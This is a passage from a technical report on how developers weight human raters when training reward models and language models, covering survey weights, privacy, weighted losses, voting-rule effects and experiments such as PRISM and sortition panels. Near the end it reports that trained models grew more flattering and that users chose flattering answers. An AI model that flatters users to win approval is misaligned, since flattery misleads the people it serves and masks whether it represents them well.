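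This was a favorable test because the researchers knew exactly which trait divided the raters. With real people, they recommend using social science research to find traits that affect both who takes part and how they answer. Petrova and colleagues found that a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Correcting for age may therefore matter most when people judge everyday conversations, though other traits could matter more for questions about religion or abortion.

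### Warning signs

Extreme weights are the easiest warning sign to spot. Orlowski and colleagues recommend checking the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of the weights, and having a second statistician review the method. If each weight represents a number of people, the weights should add up to the size of the population. Meinck notes that a large difference can reveal mistakes in the fieldwork, such as classes missing from a school's list. The population figures need checking too, since some governments may have manipulated their official statistics.

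Weights can become extreme. If a developer weighted PRISM's participants by country of birth to represent the world, the four born in China would have about 17% of the total weight and the nine born in India about 18%. One person born in China could move the result by four percentage points. The effective sample size would be below 100, no matter how the developer weighted everyone else.

A developer can test for this kind of dependence by removing the raters with the largest weights, one at a time and then in small groups, and checking whether the winner changes. Under per-capita weighting in the three-country example, each rater in Large has 0.45% of the weight, so 36 of them would have to switch from Y to X to change the winner. If two or three raters could change it, the developer should recruit more people before relying on the result.

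### The privacy cost

These corrections all require the developer to know something about its raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recording raters' traits so that later users of the data can apply post-stratification. But a few ordinary traits can be enough to identify a person. If a dataset has only one Black Reform UK supporter over 55 from a small town, anyone who knows that person may recognize them and read everything they asked the model.

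Prompts can also reveal who wrote them. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's raters to leave personally identifiable information out of their survey answers and prompts, but also asked them to talk about their values. A conversation about someone's faith or family can identify that person even without a name.

Publishing the weights without the traits can still reveal some of those traits. In the raked version of Middle, everyone with a weight of 2.88 is a woman of 40 or over. Eckman and colleagues warn that publishing weights derived from personal traits can raise confidentiality concerns, and Orlowski and colleagues put protecting respondents' identities ahead of releasing the separate parts of a weight. A developer can use broad age bands, round the weights, or let outside researchers analyze the full records under supervision without copying them, but each option makes an independent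 audit harder.

Some raters will refuse to give their ethnicity, religion or politics. Statisticians usually estimate missing traits before weighting, but a developer that does this is guessing something the person chose not to reveal. The developer can instead treat "prefer not to say" as a separate answer and leave that trait out of the person's weight, though the weighted sample will then match the population less exactly. It can also ask only for traits it has a specific plan to use.

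## Carrying the weights into training

A developer who has chosen a weight for each rater still has to make the training procedure use it. Standard code averages over comparisons and ignores who made them. Changing this takes only a few lines, but the statistical model that uses the weights can give raters more or less influence than the developer intended.

### The weighted loss

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the raters' choices. The loss on one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was 27%. After each batch of comparisons, the training procedure adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

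To apply the weights, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by *w* ÷ *n*, where *w* is the rater's weight and *n* is the number of comparisons that rater supplied. The developer then divides by the total of these multipliers in the batch:

weighted loss = Σ(*w* ÷ *n*)*ℓ* ÷ Σ(*w* ÷ *n*)

Here *ℓ* is the loss on one comparison. Dividing by *n* keeps raters from gaining extra influence by judging more comparisons, and dividing by the total keeps the adjustments about as large as in unweighted training. The same multipliers work in DPO, which also has one loss per comparison. If the developer splits a ranking of four answers into six pairs, all six count toward *n*.

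The table applies per-capita weights to the three-country example, assuming every rater supplies their country's average number of comparisons.

| Country | Weight per rater | Comparisons per rater | Weight per comparison | Relative to the average comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.450% | 5 | 0.0901% | 9.01 |
| Middle | 0.0150% | 14 | 0.0011% | 0.11 |
| Small | 0.0045% | 3 | 0.0015% | 0.15 |

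A comparison from Large counts 84 times as much as one from Middle, which exactly offsets the imbalance in the audit. Such unequal weights make training noisier. By Kish's formula, the 10,000 weighted comparisons are equivalent to about 1,230 equally weighted ones, so a batch of 64 gives roughly as steady a signal as an unweighted batch of eight.

Normalizing within small batches also weakens the weights. One comparison in ten comes from Large, so a batch of 16 has a 19% chance of containing none, and then the whole adjustment comes from Middle and Small. Averaged over many batches, Large's weight falls from 90% to 73%, and weighted support for X rises from 33.9% to about 40%. With batches of 64, Large's weight falls only to 88%. A developer can avoid the problem by giving every batch the same mix of countries, or by dividing by the average batch total instead of each batch's own total.

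Resampling is the alternative to a weighted loss. The developer draws comparisons at random, with probability proportional to *w* ÷ *n*, and then trains as usual. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the weighted loss. But in 10,000 draws, a typical comparison from Large comes up nine times, while about 90% of Middle's never come up. A weighted loss uses every comparison once per pass, but it makes a few very large adjustments. Resampling is convenient if the training software doesn't accept weights, and drawing a new sample for each pass brings in more of Middle's data. Neither method adds information about Large, since both rely on the same 200 people there.

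### From weighted support to a reward gap

When all raters judge the same two answers, X and Y, we can calculate what the reward model will learn. Let *p* be the weighted share of support for X and *d* the reward model's score for X minus its score for Y. The weighted loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of choosing X equals *p*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when *d* equals the log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

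| Scheme | Weighted support for X | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Per session | 65.4% | +0.64 |
| Per person | 60.0% | +0.41 |
| Per country | 53.3% | +0.13 |
| Per capita | 33.9% | −0.67 |

The weights work exactly as intended here. Changing them changes *p*, and the reward gap follows.

Real datasets contain thousands of prompts, and most raters see different ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, each prompt in PRISM had one rater, while Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten. If only one person has judged a prompt, nobody can outvote that person on it, whatever weight the person has. The weights then matter only because the model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. If a reward model trains long enough to memorize every comparison, it can satisfy all the raters, and the weights lose their effect on those prompts. This is one reason to limit the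 number of passes through the data.

### Why strong preferences count for less

A rater's influence can differ from the chosen weight even when the model is well trained. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains how this happens when raters care about different things to different degrees.

In this model, a list of numbers, *β*, describes how much a rater cares about each quality of an answer, such as brevity or warmth. Another list, *x*, describes how two answers differ on those qualities. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives *x·β*, which measures how strongly the rater prefers the first answer to the second. The rater picks the first answer with probability σ(*x·β*), where σ is the Bradley–Terry function that converts score gaps to probabilities. A developer who wants to maximize people's average satisfaction needs the average of all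 the raters' *β* lists.

The standard fit produces a different average. The derivation has three steps:

1. At the lowest loss, the fitted list *b* reproduces the raters' choices on average. The average of σ(*x·b*)*x* over all pairs of answers equals the average of σ(*x·β*)*x* over all pairs and raters.
2. If the differences *x* follow a bell curve, a result called Stein's lemma turns the average of σ(*x·β*)*x* for one rater into *vβ*, where *v* is the average slope of σ for that rater. A factor that depends only on the answers appears on both sides and cancels.
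3. The slope of σ is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater picks the first answer. The fitted list *b* is therefore proportional to the average of *vβ*, instead of the average of *β*.

The value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a rater picks a given answer, is 0.25 for a rater who picks each answer half the time, 0.20 for one who picks an answer 73% of the time, and 0.02 for one who picks it 98% of the time. If the developer gives a rater weight *w*, the rater's preferences enter the average with weight *w* × *p*(1 − *p*), so people with strong preferences count for less than the developer intended.

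Suppose two raters have equal weights, and one cares about brevity with a strength of 1 while the other cares about warmth with a strength of 5. In a true average, warmth matters five times as much as brevity. The values of *v* are about 0.21 and 0.075, so in the fitted list warmth matters only 1.8 times as much. If the second rater's strength were 50, the fitted ratio would rise only to 1.9. The formula from Aouad and colleagues implies a ceiling on the influence of people with extremely strong preferences, because *v* shrinks about as fast as *β* grows, although they write that the fit ends up ignoring such people.

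The ceiling exists because a comparison records only which answer the person chose. Someone who would choose an answer 99% of the time leaves almost the same record as someone who would choose it every time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

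Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights are for. If the developer wants each person to have one vote, intensity shouldn't matter, and a ceiling on its effect may be welcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who uses stake weights wants people with more to gain or lose to count for more, and the fit can cancel part of that extra weight if those people also choose more decisively.

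### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the standard loss with the Sign Estimator, which checks only whether the model picked the same winner as the rater. The standard loss trains the model to match how often people choose each answer, while the Sign Estimator trains it to match the majority's choice on each pair, giving more priority to pairs with larger majorities. The exact version is hard to optimize because it jumps between two values, one for right and one for wrong, so they use a smooth curve and make it steeper as training goes on. A developer can multiply this loss by the same weights as before.

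The method recovers the average preference if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that a rater is as likely to like an answer more than average by some amount as to like it less by that amount. The majority's choice in each pair then also has the higher average satisfaction.

To test the method without assuming symmetry, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 Americans based on their answers to a survey of about 500 questions. The model estimated each simulated person's chance of preferring one answer to another on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. With about 200,000 training comparisons, the standard fit pointed 63 degrees away from the true average preference, and the Sign Estimator 41 degrees. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the Sign Estimator. When the researchers increased the variance in people's preferences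 twelvefold, these rates were 18% and 11%. The "true" preferences belonged to simulated people, who may differ from one another in simpler ways than real people do. A later summary of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method on real human feedback.

The Sign Estimator doesn't solve the example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem. In it, 70% of people prefer one answer with a strength of 1, and 30% prefer the other with a strength of 3. The minority's answer gives higher average satisfaction, since 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. But about 53% of the recorded choices go to the majority's answer, so both the standard fit and the Sign Estimator rank that answer higher. The disagreement is lopsided, which breaks the symmetry condition. This is typical when a small group has a lot at stake, so weighting by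 stakes may still require measuring separately how much people care.

Another remedy is to use more information from each rater, such as the ratings of preference strength that developers usually discard. In 2026, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues showed that the time people take to decide can reveal the average preference when their choices alone can't. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for having raters compare three answers instead of two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about who the raters are improves the result.

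### Adding an answer can change the winner

How much a weight matters also depends on which answers the raters compare, because reward-model training ranks answers by their average support against the others, a method called the Borda rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training produces this ranking when every pair of answers is equally likely to appear in the data.

The reason is similar to the one for a single pair. When the loss is lowest, the model's predicted win rates for an answer add up to the same total as the answer's actual win rates. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answers with the highest average win rates get the highest scores.

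In the three-country example, X has 65.4% support against Y under per-session weighting. Suppose the developer adds Z, a clumsier version of Y. People who prefer X rank the answers X, Y, Z, and everyone else ranks them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Support against X | Support against Y | Support against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Y | 34.6% | | 100% | 67.3% |
| Z | 34.6% | 0% | | 17.3% |

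Y now has the highest average, so the reward model ranks it first, although people with nearly two thirds of the weight still prefer X to Y. Neither the weights nor anyone's opinion of X and Y changed. An AI model usually writes the candidate answers, so if it tends to write many weak versions of one answer, that can determine which answer ranks first.

Supporters of X could make it win again by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y. Y's average would fall to 34.6% and Z's would rise to 50%, leaving X first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

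The rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college. Because there are only two options, weighting by income group would help only if low-income students received more than half the weight.

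To find such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer, or that raters followed different instructions. They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use the same check to find prompts where the choice of weights is likely to matter.

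### Giving each view its share of the answers

Because standard training magnifies majorities, a model trained with a weak penalty can switch from almost always answering Y to almost always answering X when support for X moves from 49% to 51%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a rule under which the model gives each answer about as often as its share of support warrants. It satisfies four conditions:

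- **Monotonicity:** If raters move an answer up in their rankings, the model doesn't give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favors it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** The model gives each answer at least a certain fraction of the time that would match the share of people who rank it first. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality.
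- **Population-bounded manipulability:** A group that misreports its preferences can't push its favorite answer above a limit set by the group's size.

To apply the rule, the developer takes each answer's lowest support against any other answer and divides it by the sum of these figures for all the answers. An answer's lowest support is an upper limit on how many people rank it first, because those people prefer it in every pair. In the example with X, Y and Z, the lowest figures are 65.4%, 34.6% and 0%. They add up to 100%, so the model answers X 65.4% of the time and Y 34.6%, the same as without Z. Under per-capita weighting, it would answer X 33.9% of the time, so the choice of weights directly affects how often the model gives each answer.

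A group with a share *s* of the total weight can't raise its favorite above (*s* + 1) ÷ 2 by misreporting its preferences. For a group with 20% of the weight, the limit is 60%. If its favorite loses to any other answer by majority vote, the limit is below 50%. This protects against lying but not against fake accounts, which increase the group's apparent share.

The rule can't always be exactly proportional, because pairwise comparisons don't fully reveal people's first choices. Kim and colleagues show that with ten possible answers, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share. Datasets such as Community Alignment avoid part of this problem because raters pick the best of the several answers they are shown.

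The main objection is that some questions shouldn't have proportional answers. In the painkiller example, a model trained on the per-session weights would recommend the double dose to about one user in three. Even on matters of taste, people may prefer a reliable answer to a random one. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional in their sense and also always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. They therefore add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportional answers toward the majority's favorite. Their guarantee also covers only first choices, so it doesn't protect an answer that everybody ranks second.

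A test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The fully proportional version recommended every film at a rate of at least 49% of its share of first choices, while standard training never recommended some films. But people preferred the proportional recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. A group that misreported its preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training and less than 0.1 under a version of the new rule.

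The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with simulated raters and ten colors, the rule gave the worst-treated color about 9% of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO. On more realistic prompts, where groups preferred different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% under the rule and 13% under DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the small difference largely to errors by the AI model that sorted the answers into groups. For now, the rule best suits questions with a short list of legitimate answers, whose frequencies a developer can check.

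### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training makes the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because a pooled reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. With two simulated groups of equal size, the pooled model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

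The method has two stages. The first trains one reward model per group. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the procedure assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The second stage repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The usual penalty still limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

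In one test, 80% of the feedback favored positive film reviews and 20% favored short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. In another test, where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a pooled model beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. Max-min training raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%. The preferences in these tests came from AI models or automatic measures. A review can also easily be both positive and short, and balancing preferences is harder when one group can gain only if another loses.

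Such a conflict arises in the three-country example. Support for X is 30% in Large and 70% in Middle, so their reward gaps are −0.85 and +0.85. Suppose we set each country's scores so that X and Y average zero. Large is then worst off if the model answers X more than half the time, and Middle is worst off if it answers X less than half the time. Max-min training therefore produces a model that answers X half the time. The result would be the same if Large had a thousand people instead of a billion. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights set by the procedure. In this example, the weights must make X and Y tie, as they do with half for Large and half for Middle.

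The method ignores group size by design, and this is also the main objection to it. A very small group with unusual preferences can hold back improvements for everybody else, so whoever draws up the list of groups has great power. The result also depends on where each group's scores start. Comparisons reveal only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't affect how well they fit the data, but it can change which group looks worst off.

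A related method minimizes the largest training loss of any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) objects that this doesn't measure how far each group falls short of its own best result. Suppose one group's loss is 0.6 and can't go lower because its members disagree so much, while another group's loss is 0.59 but could fall to 0.2. The method concentrates on the first group, because lowering the second group's loss wouldn't reduce the largest loss.

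Max-min training can also fail the small groups it should protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's, because a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate. They raised win rates by up to 20% by having the groups' reward models share what the groups have in common and learn only the differences separately. Recruiting more people from small groups would also address the shortage of comparisons.

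A developer can protect minorities while still taking the sizes of other groups into account. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximize a weighted average of people's welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Max-min protection is a special case of such a limit. With a looser limit, the population weights still determine the outcome on most questions, and the developer can publish how much harm to a group it will accept. The method requires estimating each person's or group's preferences separately, so it also needs enough data from small groups.

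### Preferences that the answers never offered

None of these methods can recover a preference that raters couldn't express by choosing among the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can choose only by tone or length. Multiplying the weight of that choice by nine strengthens what the model learns about tone or length without teaching it that the rater might have preferred a religious reply.

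To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Some answers reflected traditional values and others secular ones. Another set contrasted self-expression with "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country.

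The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores. That count is generous because it includes everyone who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

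Generating more answers in the usual way did little to help. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably increase the variety of values.

A simple change to the prompt worked better. The researchers asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" all at once, so it could make each answer different from the others. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither value.

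The variety also made training more effective. In their PRISM experiment, where GPT-4o replaced the human raters, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each of the four values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat their starting versions only slightly more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment shows that the varied answers made the values learnable, but it doesn't show whether people would like the trained models.

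Community Alignment used this technique to write its candidate answers. But even with the new prompt, 40% of the sets in the test had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. A developer should therefore check a sample of answer sets for the disagreements it wants to measure before paying anyone to rate them. If some views are missing, the developer needs to write new answers and collect new ratings, because changing the weights on the old ratings won't help.

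## Testing whether the weights changed the model, and for whom

A developer can apply weights correctly and still see little change in the model, either because the raters agree on most prompts or because random variation in training hides the effect. If the model does change, it may serve one group better and another worse. Only a few experiments have looked for these effects, and most changed something else along with the weights.

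### Letting a few people choose for everyone

In an early test in the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues used the ratings participants gave 21 models in late 2023 to estimate what would happen if a small group picked one model for everybody. The test involved no training.

The researchers formed groups in seven ways. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative national sample. The other three were draws of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. Each group's choice was the model its members rated highest on average. They then calculated how satisfied the whole sample would be with that choice, and how satisfied the people left out would be, such as non-white people when only white people chose. They did this separately for the US and the UK.

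In the US, smaller groups more often picked a model the population liked less, and groups of men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. White-only groups appeared to make better choices for the population on average than representative groups, but those choices left non-white people worse off. White people are the largest group in the US sample, so 100 white raters probably give a steadier estimate of what most people like than a mixed group does. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that excluding non-white raters had improved the product.

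No choice satisfied everyone. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and even the most popular model in the US was the favorite only 45% of the time, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model that beats each of three equally good rivals 71% of the time will rank first among the four 45% of the time. So a majority could have preferred the most popular model to each of its rivals, even though it usually wasn't the favorite.

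Choosing among finished models is a cruder test than training, which can shift a model gradually. A small change in who chooses either switches the choice to another model or has no effect. The groups that chose also came from the same samples whose satisfaction the researchers measured, so the results don't show how well the choices would suit new people.

### A panel drawn by lot

Sana and colleagues trained models on PRISM to test whether feedback from a more representative group brings a model closer to the public's values. They borrowed sortition, the method citizens' assemblies use to select members by lot within demographic quotas.

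The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each group's share of the panel could differ from its share of US adults by at most a tenth of that share. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size were possible, so an algorithm set each one's chance of being drawn in a lottery. It maximized the lowest chance of selection for any rater, then the second lowest, and so on.

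The researchers used the lottery to draw one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. They trained a second model on comparisons from all 1,394 raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection in the lottery. As baselines, they trained a third model on all the data without weights and a fourth on PRISM's own representative US sample. They trained all four with DPO, starting from the same version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

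To grade the models against what the public wants, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The principles came from about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers shuffled each time.

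Weighted training beat unweighted training in 52.0% of judgments, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel beat unweighted training in 61.8% and the US sample in 57.6%. In the table, a model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Times each comparison was used | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | — | — | — | 1.49 |
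| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| All of PRISM, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

### Why did the panel win?

Sana and colleagues' own mathematics shows that the panel and the weights give every rater the same influence on average. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of selection for the panel, where each member has 1/145 of the weight. The rater's average share over all the panels the lottery could draw is 20% of 1/145, or 0.14%, which is the same as in weighted training. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values, but representation can't easily explain why the panel did so much better than the weights, so something else must account for most of the panel's larger gain.

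Repetition may also explain why the panel model ranked first. Every model received 3,538 updates, so training went through the panel's much smaller dataset about 20 times and the full dataset about twice. The four trained models rank in almost the same order by repetition as by score. The panel's training also moved the model about 15% further from its starting point than unweighted training did. To test whether that distance mattered, the researchers retrained the panel model with only 2,200 updates, which made the distances about equal. It still ranked first, with a slightly smaller lead. But the shorter training still used each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times, so the test didn't rule out an effect of repetition.

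The result could also be due to luck, because the researchers drew only one panel and a different draw could have produced a better or worse model. The confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they show how much the result might vary with other questions, but not with other raters, panels or training runs.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. PRISM's US sample did worse than the panel, so living in the US doesn't explain the panel's success. Perhaps the extra quotas for religion, education and other traits mattered more than residence, or perhaps the result had little to do with representation.

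The 52.0% result is a fairer test of weighting, because both models used the same comparisons the same number of times. But weighted training also divided each rater's weight among their comparisons, which unweighted training did not. The two-point advantage therefore combines the effect of demographic weights with the effect of weighting people equally rather than comparisons. It is also smaller than the judge's tendency to favor the longer of two answers, which won 53.7% of the time across all the models.

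The training methods ranked in the same order on smaller Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The panel's lead over unweighted training did not grow steadily with model size, although Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels does. The lead was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The lead of weighted over unweighted training did grow, from 0.04 points in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest.

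Training models on several panels of 145 members drawn at random without quotas, with the same number of updates for each, would help show whether the representative panel's demographic makeup explains the gain. If those models did as well as the one trained on the representative panel, it would not. Until then, the experiment supports at most a small benefit from weighting, as judged by one AI model against one list of principles. It also doesn't show which groups, if any, would prefer the resulting model.

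### Other experiments with real raters

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that the sortition experiment lacks. The researchers used PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Their method, SCPO, was called MCPO in an earlier draft.

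The method assigns a weight to each comparison rather than to each rater. A general-purpose reward model scores both answers. If the answer the rater chose scores higher, the comparison gets a weight of 1. If the rejected answer scores one point higher, the weight falls to 0.37, and at two points it falls to 0.14. An optional filter first removes the comparisons in which the general-purpose model scored the chosen answer higher. The table shows how often the reward models predicted the choices of new raters from the same country, averaged over the seven countries.

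| Training | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No country data | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All the country's comparisons, weighted equally | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter and weights, adjusted settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The best version improved on equal weights by 1.3 points in the smaller reward model and 0.1 points in the larger one. Some countries changed by more than these averages. In the smaller reward model, filtering and weighting raised accuracy for Mexico from 60.9% to 67.7% but lowered it for South Africa from 61.8% to 60.4%. The researchers included countries with more than 20 participants and set aside about 15% of participants for testing, so a country near that minimum had only three or four people in its test set. The error bars come from shuffling the training data and don't measure how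 much the results depend on those few people.

To check whether the filter helped only by shrinking the dataset, Oh and colleagues removed the same number of comparisons at random. Accuracy was 60.3% with random removal and 63.7% with the filter. The choice of which comparisons to remove therefore mattered, at least for the smaller reward model.

However, the weights reduce the influence of raters who strongly disagree with the general model, rather than giving minorities more influence. On comparisons where the rater and the general model disagreed, the smaller reward model predicted the rater's choice 27% of the time with equal weights and 18% with the new weights alone. The researchers intended the weights to keep unusual or low-quality preferences from dominating. The earlier draft, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, gives examples of answers with extreme scores,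 including one about cheesecake followed by stray computer code and one that describes a political party as being for white middle-aged people. The code is clearly a defect, but a rater could sincerely prefer the political answer, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change in weights by replacing one group's feedback with another's. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained models on equal amounts of feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants. They repeated this with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters.

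Models trained on women's feedback were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about five points higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and also with feedback from white participants than from Black participants. These differences come from moving all the weight from one group to another, so ordinary corrections may have much smaller effects. Raising women's share of the weight from 30% to 50%, as in Middle, is a fifth of a complete switch, so toxicity would fall by about 0.7 points if the effect is proportional.

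How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained model, while training on majority verdicts reduced it by 15.8. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9, but this also discarded most of the data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, as majority verdicts do, but it reduced toxicity by 22.9 points. The advantage of using every rating over majority verdicts therefore probably came from keeping information about the minority's view rather than from having more labels.

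GPT-4o-mini scored the models, and its scores matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. These scores show that the choice of raters can change a model's behavior, but not whom the change helps. The men in the study rated the same answers as less toxic than the women did, so the men might be just as satisfied with a model that scores as more toxic. To find out, Ali and colleagues would have needed men and women to judge both models.

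The follow-up study *PRISM-X* did have people rate the models, without telling them which was which. Compared with the starting model, they rated a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and a model adapted to their own feedback 5.8 points higher. For these participants, personalization added only about 1.5 points beyond pooled training. Changing the weights in one shared model may help the average person even less, since that model still has to serve people who disagree. One group could still benefit a lot when the average gain is small, and a better personalization method might produce larger gains.

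Kirk and colleagues also found that part of the improvement came from length. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the starting version, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. The trained models were also more flattering, and participants tended to choose more flattering answers. A weighting scheme could therefore win a comparison because its model gives longer or more flattering answers, without representing anyone better.

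### Experiments with simulated raters

In a simulation, researchers know exactly what each rater wants. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred short answers, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons correctly predicted 56% of one group's choices and about 41% of the choices in each of the other two groups. When the researchers sorted raters into clusters and trained a separate reward model for each cluster, accuracy rose to between 64% and 73%.

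Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a majority dominating the data. But all three groups had 20 raters, and each rater judged between 15 and 18 prompts, so no group could have supplied much more than a third of the comparisons. Giving the groups equal weights would barely have changed the result. The experiment shows that one reward model can fail several groups whose tastes conflict, but it gives little evidence of how often real groups conflict so sharply.

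Simulated people have also replaced human judges. When the simulated raters in *PRISM-X* judged transcripts of real people's conversations, their overall results correlated with the human ones at 0.99, but they reversed the order of the top two models. For individual conversations, they picked the person's favorite 40% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. An AI judge can therefore be good at spotting large differences but poor at comparing two similar weighting schemes, which is what most developers need to do.

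### A test protocol

A better test would train models that differ only in their weights and have new people judge them:

1. Before training, choose the schemes to compare, the groups to report and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Train one model per scheme from the same starting point, on the same comparisons and for the same number of updates. Repeat each with several random seeds.
3. Train another model with the same weights shuffled at random among the raters.
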